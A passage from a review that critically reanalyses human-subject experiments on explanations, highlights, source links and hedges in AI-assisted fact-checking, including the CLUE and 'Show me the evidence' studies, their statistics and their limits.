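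The table shows the combined share of first places for CLUE's two versions and the mean rank of each kind of explanation. Lower ranks are better.

| Criterion | First places for CLUE | Mean rank, baseline | Mean rank, CLUE with spans in the prompt | Mean rank, CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73.0% | 2.025 | 1.892 | 1.867 |
| Coverage | 72.2% | 1.967 | 1.775 | 1.758 |
| Non-redundancy | 76.2% | 2.050 | 1.908 | 1.833 |
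| Consistency | 72.1% | 1.875 | 1.783 | 1.817 |
| Overall quality | 67.8% | 1.967 | 1.908 | 1.925 |

Two of the three explanations that participants ranked came from CLUE, so random rankings would put CLUE first 67% of the time. CLUE came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality, six points and one point above that level. Sun and colleagues conclude that participants consistently preferred CLUE because its explanations came first about twice as often as the baseline's, but random rankings would produce the same ratio.

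If the 120 rankings were random and independent, CLUE's share would fall between 58% and 75% about 95% of the time. Only the non-redundancy result lies outside this range. The real range is probably wider, because each participant supplied ten of the rankings and participants' preferences differ.

### Ties and agreement between raters

Participants could give two explanations the same rank if the two seemed almost identical, and they evidently did so quite often. Three different ranks add up to 6, but the mean ranks for consistency add up to only 5.475. If every ranking started at 1, a tie between two explanations would lower the sum by one or two points, and a three-way tie would lower it by three. Under that assumption, between 18% and 53% of the consistency rankings contained a tie, as did between 7% and 20% of the overall quality rankings.

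These ties affect the share of first places CLUE would get by chance. Suppose a participant always finds the two CLUE versions identical and prefers them to the baseline in half of the cases. If each tied explanation counts as a first place, CLUE's share is 67%. If a shared first place counts once, CLUE's share is 50%, and a result of 73% would be impressive. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties, so comparing CLUE's result with 67% could be too harsh.

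Mean ranks avoid most of this problem and also show small differences. For helpfulness, the baseline's mean rank is 0.15 worse than the average of the two CLUE versions. Without ties, that gap would mean a CLUE explanation beat the baseline in 55% of direct comparisons, and the 0.05 gap for overall quality would mean 52%.

The differences also vary by dataset. On DRUID, CLUE without steering beat the baseline on only one of the five criteria, coverage. On HealthVer, CLUE with steering and the baseline had the same mean rank for overall quality, 2.033.

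Sun and colleagues see a mild trade-off between the two versions of CLUE, since steering improved faithfulness but the version without it ranked slightly higher for overall quality. Across 120 rankings, the difference between mean ranks of 1.908 and 1.925 is only two rank points in total. One participant swapping first and third place on a single claim could have produced it. Sun's thesis instead describes the version without steering as more helpful, but the steered version had the better mean rank for helpfulness.

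Agreement between participants was mostly very low. Sun and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They report 20 values, one for each criterion in each of four sets of claims. They describe agreement as moderate to low, but 16 values are below 0.1, and only two, 0.44 and 0.49, could count as moderate. Both come from one set of DRUID claims and concern consistency and coverage, the criteria with the most ties on DRUID, and heavy ties can make W unreliable.

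Three people ranking at random would still show some agreement, with an average W of 0.33, so values near 0.01 suggest that rankings of different claims were pooled. If the 30 rankings in each set were treated as coming from 30 raters, random rankings would give an average of 0.03, and 13 of the 20 reported values are below that. On this reading, in most cases no kind of explanation ranked above the others more consistently than expected by chance.

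The rankings are therefore compatible with a slight preference for CLUE, most plausibly on coverage and non-redundancy, but also with almost no preference. A fairer test would compare one version of CLUE directly with the baseline, so that each would win 50% of the time by chance. If CLUE's true win rate were 55%, a study would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, and this study had 120 for each version.

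### A decision experiment with 208 people

*Show me the evidence* reports an experiment in which lay participants worked with a simulated fact-checking system and decided when to rely on it.

The researchers first tried out the task on five people who thought aloud as they worked. At first, participants decided whether each claim was true or false. They mostly read the evidence and ignored the system, since the evidence was often enough to answer the question. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore asked participants to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Participants had five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and the explanation disappeared.

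The 208 participants came from Prolific and were native English speakers. Each assessed the same eight claims from DRUID in random order. The system's verdict was right for four claims and wrong for the other four. Within each group of four, its certainty was above 50% for two claims and below 50% for the other two.

The explanation differed between participants:

- 70 people received certainty explanations made with the CLUE method.
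- 69 received verdict explanations, which the same model wrote in answer to a prompt that asked for reasons for the verdict.
- 69 received no real explanation, only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty score.

All participants saw the verdict and the score and could click to open two evidence passages. After each decision, they reported what they had used, how confident they were and how useful the explanation had been. At the end, they rated how helpful the explanations were overall and how much they trusted the system.

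The researchers expected certainty explanations to be more useful than verdict explanations and to reduce overreliance, which means accepting the model's verdict when it is wrong. The main results were:

| Measure | Certainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
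| Used it when certainty was high | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Used it when certainty was low | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Usefulness, rated after each decision (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Helpfulness, rated at the end (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

Participants used the AI's correct predictions about twice as often as its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the AI's prediction (p = 0.164). The version of the paper in Sun's thesis adds a test for wrong predictions only, which also found no significant difference (p = 0.307).

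As expected, people with certainty explanations used wrong advice least often. But they also used correct advice least often, which suggests general caution more than better judgement. If using a correct prediction and researching a wrong one both count as good decisions, the share of good decisions was 69.6% with certainty explanations, 68.3% with verdict explanations and 68.7% with neither. A difference of about one percentage point is too small to matter in practice, even if it is real.

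Certainty explanations also did not make people respond more strongly to the certainty score. The gap between high-certainty and low-certainty predictions was 12 points with certainty explanations, 16 with verdict explanations and 21 with no explanation. The researchers found no significant difference between these gaps, or in how well explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The p-values reported for these two tests (0.749 and 0.909) match a chi-squared test, although the researchers present the statistics as F values. If they were F values, those statistics would give p-values of 0.56 and 0.83, which are also not significant.

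### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A non-significant result doesn't show that certainty explanations have no effect. The researchers chose the number of participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Judging by the test for wrong predictions, participants' rates of overreliance had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, so a medium effect would mean that one group differed from the other two by about 15 points. The experiment could easily have missed anything much smaller.

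The same figures give rough 95% confidence intervals. Certainty explanations lowered the use of wrong advice by 3.4 points compared with no explanation (from a 12.8-point reduction to a 6.0-point increase), and by 7.4 points compared with verdict explanations (from a 16.8-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase). So certainty explanations could prevent a third of the mistakes people make without them, or cause some extra ones.

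Each person faced only four wrong predictions, so a difference of 7.4 points amounts to 0.3 of a decision per person. A similar experiment would need about 230 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and about 1,100 per group for the difference of 3.4 points.

Adding participants would not make up for the small number of claims. Only four claims had a wrong verdict, so a single unusual one would make up a quarter of the overreliance result. Every group assessed the same claims, so the comparison between explanation types is still fair, but a different set of claims could change the results.

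This matters more for the effect of certainty because the researchers used different claims for high and low certainty, chosen by the model's own scores, rather than showing the same claim with a high score to some people and a low score to others. The high-certainty claims may have had clearer evidence, which would have led people to rely on those predictions more even without seeing a score. Participants reported using the score in only 31% of their decisions, compared with 68% for the evidence and 52% for the explanation.

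### Why the certainty score could not help

A certainty explanation could point people to a conflict or a mistake in how the model used the evidence, or help them judge how much weight to give the certainty score. The experiment could detect only the first benefit, because the score contained no information about whether the verdict was right.

That follows from the balanced selection of claims. Half of the high-certainty verdicts were wrong, and half of the low-certainty verdicts were right. Someone who used every high-certainty prediction and did more research on every low-certainty one would have made four good decisions out of eight, no better than tossing a coin would be expected to do. Balancing the claims is a sensible way to separate the effects of certainty and correctness, but even a perfect understanding of the score could not have improved anyone's decisions. An experiment with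 a well-calibrated verifier, whose low-certainty verdicts were wrong more often than its high-certainty ones, might show a benefit.

The score was also hard to interpret. The instructions described it as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct, with 99% as very high and 1% as very low. It was calculated from the entropy of the label probabilities, but *Show me the evidence* doesn't give the formula for converting entropy to a percentage. The main text refers to two labels, "True" and "False", while the formula in the appendix includes a third for insufficient evidence.

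The percentage is probably rescaled entropy. If so, the windmill verdict's 31% would mean a probability of about 0.81 with two labels, which is higher than the range calculated earlier for three. Participants could not have known this.

The same problem affects the division into high and low certainty. On this conversion, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability of 0.89 with two labels, or between 0.76 and 0.84 with three. A verdict could count as "low certainty" even though the model gave it a much higher probability than the alternatives. The explanations may have added to the confusion, since they gave reasons for doubt without correcting what the score seemed to mean. In the thesis version, the researchers acknowledge that people differ in what they regard as high or low certainty, but that is a separate issue from what the score measures.

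### Evidence in every condition

All participants could read the evidence, regardless of which explanation they saw. 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. This rate is much higher than in earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, probably because the passages were on the same page and took one click to open.

Reading the evidence could be enough to discover a mistake. For the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics", the system gave the verdict "True" with 73% certainty. One passage states that most brands' bags contain plastic, "but not all tea bags", and the other mentions a brand whose bags are made from sugar cane fibres. Anyone who read either passage carefully would have had good reason to reject the verdict, even without an explanation. An explanation could help more if the evidence were longer or more technical.

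Warren and her colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system's output successfully regardless of the explanation. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group without evidence, so it can't show how much the evidence contributed. The thesis version reports that people used the AI's prediction less often when they said they had used the evidence. This could be because the evidence revealed mistakes, or because people checked the evidence when they already doubted the system, as one participant described doing.

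The clearest sign that written explanations changed behaviour is how many people opened all the evidence. Of those given no explanation, 83% did, compared with 55% of those given certainty explanations and 57% of those given verdict explanations. The groups made good decisions at about the same rate, so explanations may have let some people skip passages without making noticeably worse decisions. This could help a fact-checker with many claims to check, but it could be dangerous when the explanation leaves out the passage that matters, as the windmill explanation did with Evidence 2.

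The researchers removed the sources' names and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable, so that people wouldn't simply trust familiar outlets. Participants often complained about this, and some tried to guess how good a source was from its style, format or use of statistics. Several seem to have treated numbers in themselves as a sign of credibility.

Hiding the sources also didn't work completely, because the two tea bag passages each name the company they come from. Both companies sell plastic-free tea bags, so a reader who noticed this could reasonably discount their warnings about ordinary tea bags, despite being told to assume the passages were reliable. Neither kind of explanation accounts for this conflict of interest, although it is an obvious reason to be less certain.

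### Edited explanations and a missing comparison

The researchers tidied up CLUE's output and filled in its gaps before participants saw it. This kept differences in length and layout from affecting the results. But the results therefore apply to edited explanations, and a fact-checking system that ran CLUE without this editing might produce texts that people find harder to use.

The edits did not correct the errors described earlier, such as the wrong percentage of gun owners in the background-check explanation. Such errors could distract readers or warn them that the system is unreliable. Participants' comments support both possibilities. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Another, in the certainty group, found some explanations helpful but others "very contradictory". The experiment tested one imperfect set of certainty explanations,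 so better ones might have produced a different result.

The experiment also had no group that saw certainty explanations from CLUE's baseline prompt, in which the model selects its own spans, so it can't show whether taking the spans from the model's attention affects readers. The ranking study did compare CLUE with the baseline, but it didn't ask participants to make a decision. Neither study therefore tested whether CLUE's more faithful spans lead to better decisions than the baseline's spans.

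To test whether the choice of spans matters, another group could receive explanations with the same layout but with spans picked at random from the claim and the evidence. If those explanations worked as well as CLUE's, the benefit would come from having something to read or from being directed to the passages.

### Helpful explanations and better decisions

Participants in the decision experiment appreciated the written explanations even though their decisions were no better. At the end, they rated how far the explanations had helped in "determining how reliable the system was". On a five-point scale, they scored both types of written explanation about half a point higher than the sentence that repeated the verdict, a statistically significant difference. The two written types did not differ significantly. The printed scale labels both 2 and 4 "somewhat helpful", presumably by mistake. If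 participants saw those labels, some of the scores would be ambiguous.

In the ratings after each decision, only verdict explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation. Sun and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that people found explanations of uncertainty more helpful than the verdict and score alone. This is correct for the rating at the end, but ordinary verdict explanations did at least as well, and neither kind significantly affected reliance.

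There was little sign that certainty explanations helped people judge the system's reliability by telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. The difference between how often people used right and wrong predictions was 39 points with certainty explanations, 37 with verdict explanations and 37 with neither. People may have felt better informed without getting better at the task, although a small improvement could have gone undetected. Their average confidence in their own decisions was almost the same in all three groups, between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7.

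Participants may also give low ratings to useful explanations. Averaged over all groups, they rated explanations 5.30 out of 7 when the system was right and 4.56 when it was wrong, which is when a warning is most valuable. A participant who noticed a bad argument in an explanation and rejected the verdict would have benefited from the explanation, but might still have given it a low score. A developer who selected explanations by their ratings might therefore remove some that expose mistakes.

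Participants who trusted the system more were more likely to use its predictions (a correlation of 0.43) and its explanations (0.26), and less likely to use the evidence (−0.29). But Warren and her colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and use of the predictions within each of the three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35. These figures can't all be right, because the groups had similar average levels of trust and reliance, so combining them could not turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. The positive figure fits better with what participants wrote, but only a reanalysis of the data could show which is correct.

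Even the positive correlation would not show that raising trust is desirable, because using the system's predictions was the wrong choice for half of the claims. A high helpfulness ranking in the CLUE study has the same limitation, because participants made no decisions and could not find out later that a convincing explanation had supported a wrong verdict. Researchers could have the same people decide first, then rate the explanation before and after learning whether the verdict was right. A large change in the ratings would show how much of an explanation's apparent helpfulness came from agreeing with a verdict that people already believed.

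## Experiments on highlights, sources and stated confidence

The certainty explanations in *Show me the evidence* combined quoted words from the evidence, reasons written by a model, and a percentage. They had no clear effect on people's decisions, but one part could have helped while another did harm. Other researchers have tested highlights, written reasons, links to sources and expressions of doubt more or less separately. Most wanted to know whether people would stop accepting wrong answers.

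### Cheaper checking or persuasion

Two common accounts describe how an explanation affects someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer. In the first, the explanation makes the answer quicker to check. For example, someone who reads that the 51-country comparison conflicts with the vitamin D claim can find that passage in seconds and judge it. In the second, the explanation persuades people because it is fluent and detailed, whether or not it is true.

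The accounts predict different patterns. Let $a_R$ be the share of the model's right answers that people accept and $a_W$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Persuasion should raise both. Cheaper checking should raise $a_R$ and lower $a_W$, or save time without changing either. If the question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability $q$, people's accuracy is

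$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

In several of these experiments, the model was right half of the time. Participants' accuracy is then $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_R - a_W)$, which stays the same if both acceptance rates rise by the same amount. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 80% and of wrong answers from 40% to 50%. Accuracy is 65% before and after, so average accuracy alone would not show that the explanation persuaded participants to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

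### Written reasons compared with passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. Each person got 20 claims from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons" (true). One group of 16 saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw one of the following:

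- ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each;
- a short explanation by ChatGPT, which included its verdict;
- two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false;
- the paragraphs and the single explanation together.

The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Its single explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where that verdict was right and claims where it was wrong, even for groups that never saw the verdict.

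| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

With an explanation, people agreed with 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. People who saw only the claim would have agreed with 61% and 51%. Agreement rose in both cases, as the persuasion account predicts, but it rose more for right verdicts (26 points) than for wrong ones (14 points), so people were not just being persuaded by fluent text. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7%). For example, ChatGPT labelled as false a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it.

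Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation. Some people may have accepted wrong verdicts because they trusted ChatGPT, and would have done so even without an explanation.

The results for passages fit better with the idea that people use them to check the verdict. Passages raised agreement with right verdicts by 18 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 5. But people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 with an explanation, and overall accuracy was nearly the same (73% and 74%). The explanation saved time by letting people skip the evidence rather than by making it easier to check.

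People who got both took 2.7 minutes, so they evidently read the passages. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offers no benefit over passages alone, but 16 people per group is too few to really establish that. Weighting the two accuracy figures by how often ChatGPT was right gives about 77% for the combination and about 74% for passages, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

### Arguments for both sides

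The two-sided condition is the closest of these to a certainty explanation, since explaining a divided verdict honestly requires evidence from both sides. It raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Both changes were statistically significant. *Show me the evidence* found a similar but much weaker pattern, in which people given certainty explanations used both right and wrong advice a little less.

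Much of the change may be due to the missing verdict. People who saw both arguments had to choose between them, and 41.8% of the reasons they gave were about which side was more convincing. How convincing an argument seemed could be a poor guide, because the model also produced made-up support for the wrong side. One claim falsely ranked Joe Torre third in career wins as a baseball manager, and the supporting argument repeated that ranking as if Wikipedia had confirmed it.

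In another 26.9% of the reasons, people noticed that the two arguments agreed. ChatGPT had sometimes failed to produce an argument for the assigned side, or had produced one that was framed as a rebuttal but conceded the point. This agreement gave readers useful information about how one-sided the evidence was. A certainty explanation could deliberately give the same cue by stating that no passage supports the opposite verdict.

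### Links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without explanations. In its main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. They checked that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

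| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average accuracy | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.61 |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers *more* often than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people already believed. The agreement rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary questions, but the differences between rows are still informative.

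Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong ones by 4.6, but the paper reports no significant difference between these increases. People rated the quality of the justification almost identically for right and wrong answers, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. This is strong evidence for persuasion, because people did not distinguish good reasons from bad ones in these ratings.

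Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, as the checking hypothesis predicts. The difference between the two effects was significant. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Participants opened at least one link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had links, depending on the condition. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links.

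If both groups would otherwise have scored 19.5%, a little over half of the benefit came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. The rest came from people who had links and ignored them, which is odd. Their 4.7-point advantage is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. It could also reflect differences between people who clicked and people who didn't, since participants chose whether to click. An experiment that opened the pages automatically for half of the participants would give a cleaner estimate of how much reading them helps.

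In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. They checked sources in 30 cases and still agreed with a wrong answer in four of them.

### Visible contradictions

Three of the twelve explanations that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, GPT-4o said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and an average of 73.2% of those without an explanation. Consistent explanations therefore increased overreliance by about ten points, while those with a visible contradiction had roughly no effect.

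This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not plan the contradictions. They arose on three particular questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. Still, the result agrees with what participants told Si and colleagues. It also implies that the explanations protected people by contradicting themselves. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

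CLUE is supposed to show readers conflicts between passages, which can occur even when the verdict is right. In the Brazil example, by contrast, the answer contradicts its own reasons, which shows that the answer is wrong. Readers who treated every conflict as a sign of error would reject many good verdicts.

### Highlighted words

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) tested displays of the attribution methods described earlier. They showed 12 political headlines, half of them true, to 180 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Every headline carried a label from an automated fact-checker. One group of 30 saw only the label, and five groups of 30 also saw an explanation in the style of LIME, SHAP, attention weights, social media comments or news excerpts.

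The researchers drew the explanations by hand to look like the output of real systems. They gave the LIME, SHAP and attention displays the same word scores, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation. LIME and SHAP used colours to show whether a word counted for or against the headline. The attention display used one colour, with darker shades for more important words.

Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from false to true, and the researchers converted the ratings into a score for agreement with the label. Average agreement was 3.49 with SHAP, 3.24 with the label alone and 3.21 with attention. SHAP's lead was about half a standard deviation over the label alone, a medium effect, and slightly larger over attention. The type of explanation accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in agreement and had no effect on whether people would share the story.

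Since SHAP and attention displayed the same scores, the extra agreement can't come from better information about which words mattered. It could come from the direction, which is informative, or from a more impressive picture. Lim and Perrault favour visual impact, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't reveal overreliance, because the fact-checker's labels were evidently always right. They also found that ratings varied less between people with LIME and SHAP, and took this to mean people were more confident. But they did not ask about confidence, and people can also give similar ratings because they all follow the same label.

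Older studies of highlights had mixed results. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, built four interpretable detectors and found that explanations helped people adjust their trust to the limitations they perceived in a model. This is encouraging, but people who perceive a model's limitations may still miss a particular mistake. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied sentiment classification and question answering. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), summarizing that study in *I'm Not Sure, But*, report that showing the system's numerical confidence improved people's performance, but they also list it among studies in which explanations were ineffective or increased overreliance.

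### Highlights in a page that people can use

The most recent of these experiments, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), tested highlights as a tool for checking the answers of web agents, AI systems that carry out online tasks such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. GPT-5.4 reads the agent's log and picks the pages the answer is based on. HANSEL's interface then reopens these pages with the agent's filters and searches applied, and highlights the relevant parts in red.

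Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and an ordinary interface with the answer and source links for the other half. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log.

| Measure | Links and log | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to a correct answer | 167.7 | 130.4 |
| Effort (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Correct final answer, agent right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
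| Correct final answer, agent wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Checking took about a fifth less time and accuracy did not fall, as the first account predicts. The accuracy gains were not significant, and each amounted to only two answers out of 28. HANSEL combined highlights with live pages, short titles and restored filters, so the study can't show how much the highlights contributed. But ten participants reported that the highlights directed them to the relevant evidence.

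People used HANSEL's evidence pages very differently from plain links. They looked at the pages in all 56 tasks, and in 54 of them right after reading the agent's answer. A researcher was watching and had told them to submit the correct answer, so people working alone would probably check less. But they had the same instructions with the ordinary interface, where they often reopened websites and repeated the agent's steps by hand.

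The rise in confidence is harder to interpret, because participants became much surer of their answers while their accuracy improved by a statistically uncertain seven points. Some only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, without asking whether those steps were right. HANSEL can make this worse when it selects the wrong material. In a separate test, 86 of its 532 highlighted snippets (16%) were irrelevant to the answer or did not appear on the page.

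HANSEL speeds up checking by highlighting text that helps people judge whether the agent's answer is correct. It does not read the agent's internal numbers, and nobody measured whether the highlighted text had influenced the answer. For checking, a highlight that justifies the answer may serve people better than one that faithfully shows the agent relied on a meaningless word match. Faithful highlights would be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the system on other tasks.

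Adding more text does not replace this kind of access. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Eason Chen and colleagues on tutoring decisions as evidence that additional explanations can take up people's time without making their decisions more accurate.

### Hedges

Verbal hedges isolate the effect of stating uncertainty because they give no reasons for it. Kim and colleagues tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an invented AI search engine, based on output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI, and all four groups could search the internet.

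| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, which Kim and colleagues attributed, based on an exploratory analysis, to fewer people accepting wrong answers. General hedges had a smaller, non-significant effect. The researchers conclude that the precise wording matters, but their direct comparisons of the two hedged groups support this only for people's willingness to use the system again, which was lower with first-person hedges. Agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

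The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one, so people could not have used hedges to pick out mistakes. *Show me the evidence* found no measurable benefit from an equally uninformative score. Hedges may have helped where the score did not because they prompted some people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The group without AI, nearly all of whom searched, was the most accurate, so almost anything that moved people from a system with 50% accuracy to a search engine would have helped.

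In the first-person group, though, accuracy was about the same for hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%). The hedges seem to have worked as a general warning about the system, making people more careful even when an answer sounded sure. This fits neither account of explanations very well, because the hedges gave people more reason to check answers without making checking easier.

The same experiment casts doubt on self-reports of checking. Across the groups, people opened a link for 31% to 35% of the answers but said they had based 64% to 72% of their final answers on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough to assume the answer was right.

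People also respond very differently to phrases with nearly the same meaning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

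Every percentage in the list is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" would then be eight judgements, and small differences further up the scale mean little. The drop to 4% is far too large to be chance, and far larger than anything in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. In that experiment, a full paragraph with links followed the hedge, so people had other material to consider. A certainty explanation would likewise surround its statement of doubt with a page of quotations and reasons, and the doubt might influence readers much less as a result.

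Hedges that tracked correctness should help more than these random ones. Kim and colleagues describe Radensky and colleagues' experiment on music recommendations, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most and did not encourage overreliance. They also point to studies in programming and search that highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's output, and consider this approach promising when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Such highlights mark what the reader should check, while CLUE explains why the model is unsure.

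### How the model's accuracy changes the comparison

In most of these experiments the model was wrong far more often than people would tolerate in practice. The accuracy formula gives a rough idea of how the comparisons would change with a better model. In the data from Si and colleagues, people are 8 points more accurate with a single explanation than with passages when the model is right, and 19 points less accurate when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability $q$, the two are equally good when $8q = 19(1-q)$, or $q = 0.70$, and above that people would be more accurate on average with the explanation. By the same calculation, arguments on both sides are better than a single explanation only if the model is right less than 60% of the time.

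If the model were 95% accurate, people would judge 84% of claims correctly with one explanation, 78% with passages and 72% with arguments for both sides. Persuasion would do more good than harm on average, because most of what it led people to believe would be true. But people would be right more often, 95% of the time, if they accepted every verdict without reading anything.

These figures assume that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, which is unlikely. People who knew that a model was usually right would probably question it less, and its remaining mistakes might come with more coherent reasons. The calculation also treats all errors alike, but a fact-checking organisation may consider publishing a false ruling worse than doing an hour of unnecessary research. At 95% accuracy, passages would become the better choice only if accepting a wrong verdict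 did more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which seems plausible for some health claims.

Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when the model is likely to be right and the raw passages when it is likely to be wrong. In their data, a system that always made this choice correctly would bring people to about 80% accuracy, compared with about 76% for always showing the explanation. An imperfect certainty score would improve accuracy less. People might also learn that the model is unsure when they see passages without an explanation.

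## What fact-checkers say they need

The experiments described so far mostly tested lay people, who spent a few minutes on each claim and did not have to defend their answers in public. Professional fact-checkers find their own evidence and publish the result under their organisation's name. In interviews, they ask for explanations of a tool's uncertainty, which CLUE tries to provide. But they mostly want those explanations to cover where the evidence came from and what is missing, and CLUE's explanations cover neither.

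### Explanations at each stage of the work

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. All three researchers also worked on CLUE. Eight participants worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. In video calls of about an hour, the participants described how they had checked a recent claim, which tools they used and what they would want to know about a tool's output. Their answers varied with the stage of the work.

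| Stage | What they used AI tools for | What they wanted explained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims | Monitoring social media and live debates | Very little |
| Finding evidence | Locating places, spotting bots, searching long documents | Sources checked, why a document is relevant, which part matters, what is missing |
| Reaching a verdict | Detecting AI-generated images, audio and video | The evidence used, the reasons for uncertainty, the steps taken, the training data |
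| Writing up | Editing and summarising | Enough detail for readers to repeat the check |

Most participants did not care how a tool chose which claims to suggest, since a bad suggestion does little harm. One Nigerian journalist had noticed that a debate-monitoring tool picked out superlatives and figures, and this informal understanding was enough for him to judge its suggestions.

For verdicts, fact-checkers wanted to see which parts of the evidence had led to the result, so they could check them. A US journalist said she would still open every source a tool cited and compare it with the tool's account. This is the best support in the interviews for showing spans, because a quoted phrase shows the reader where to look.

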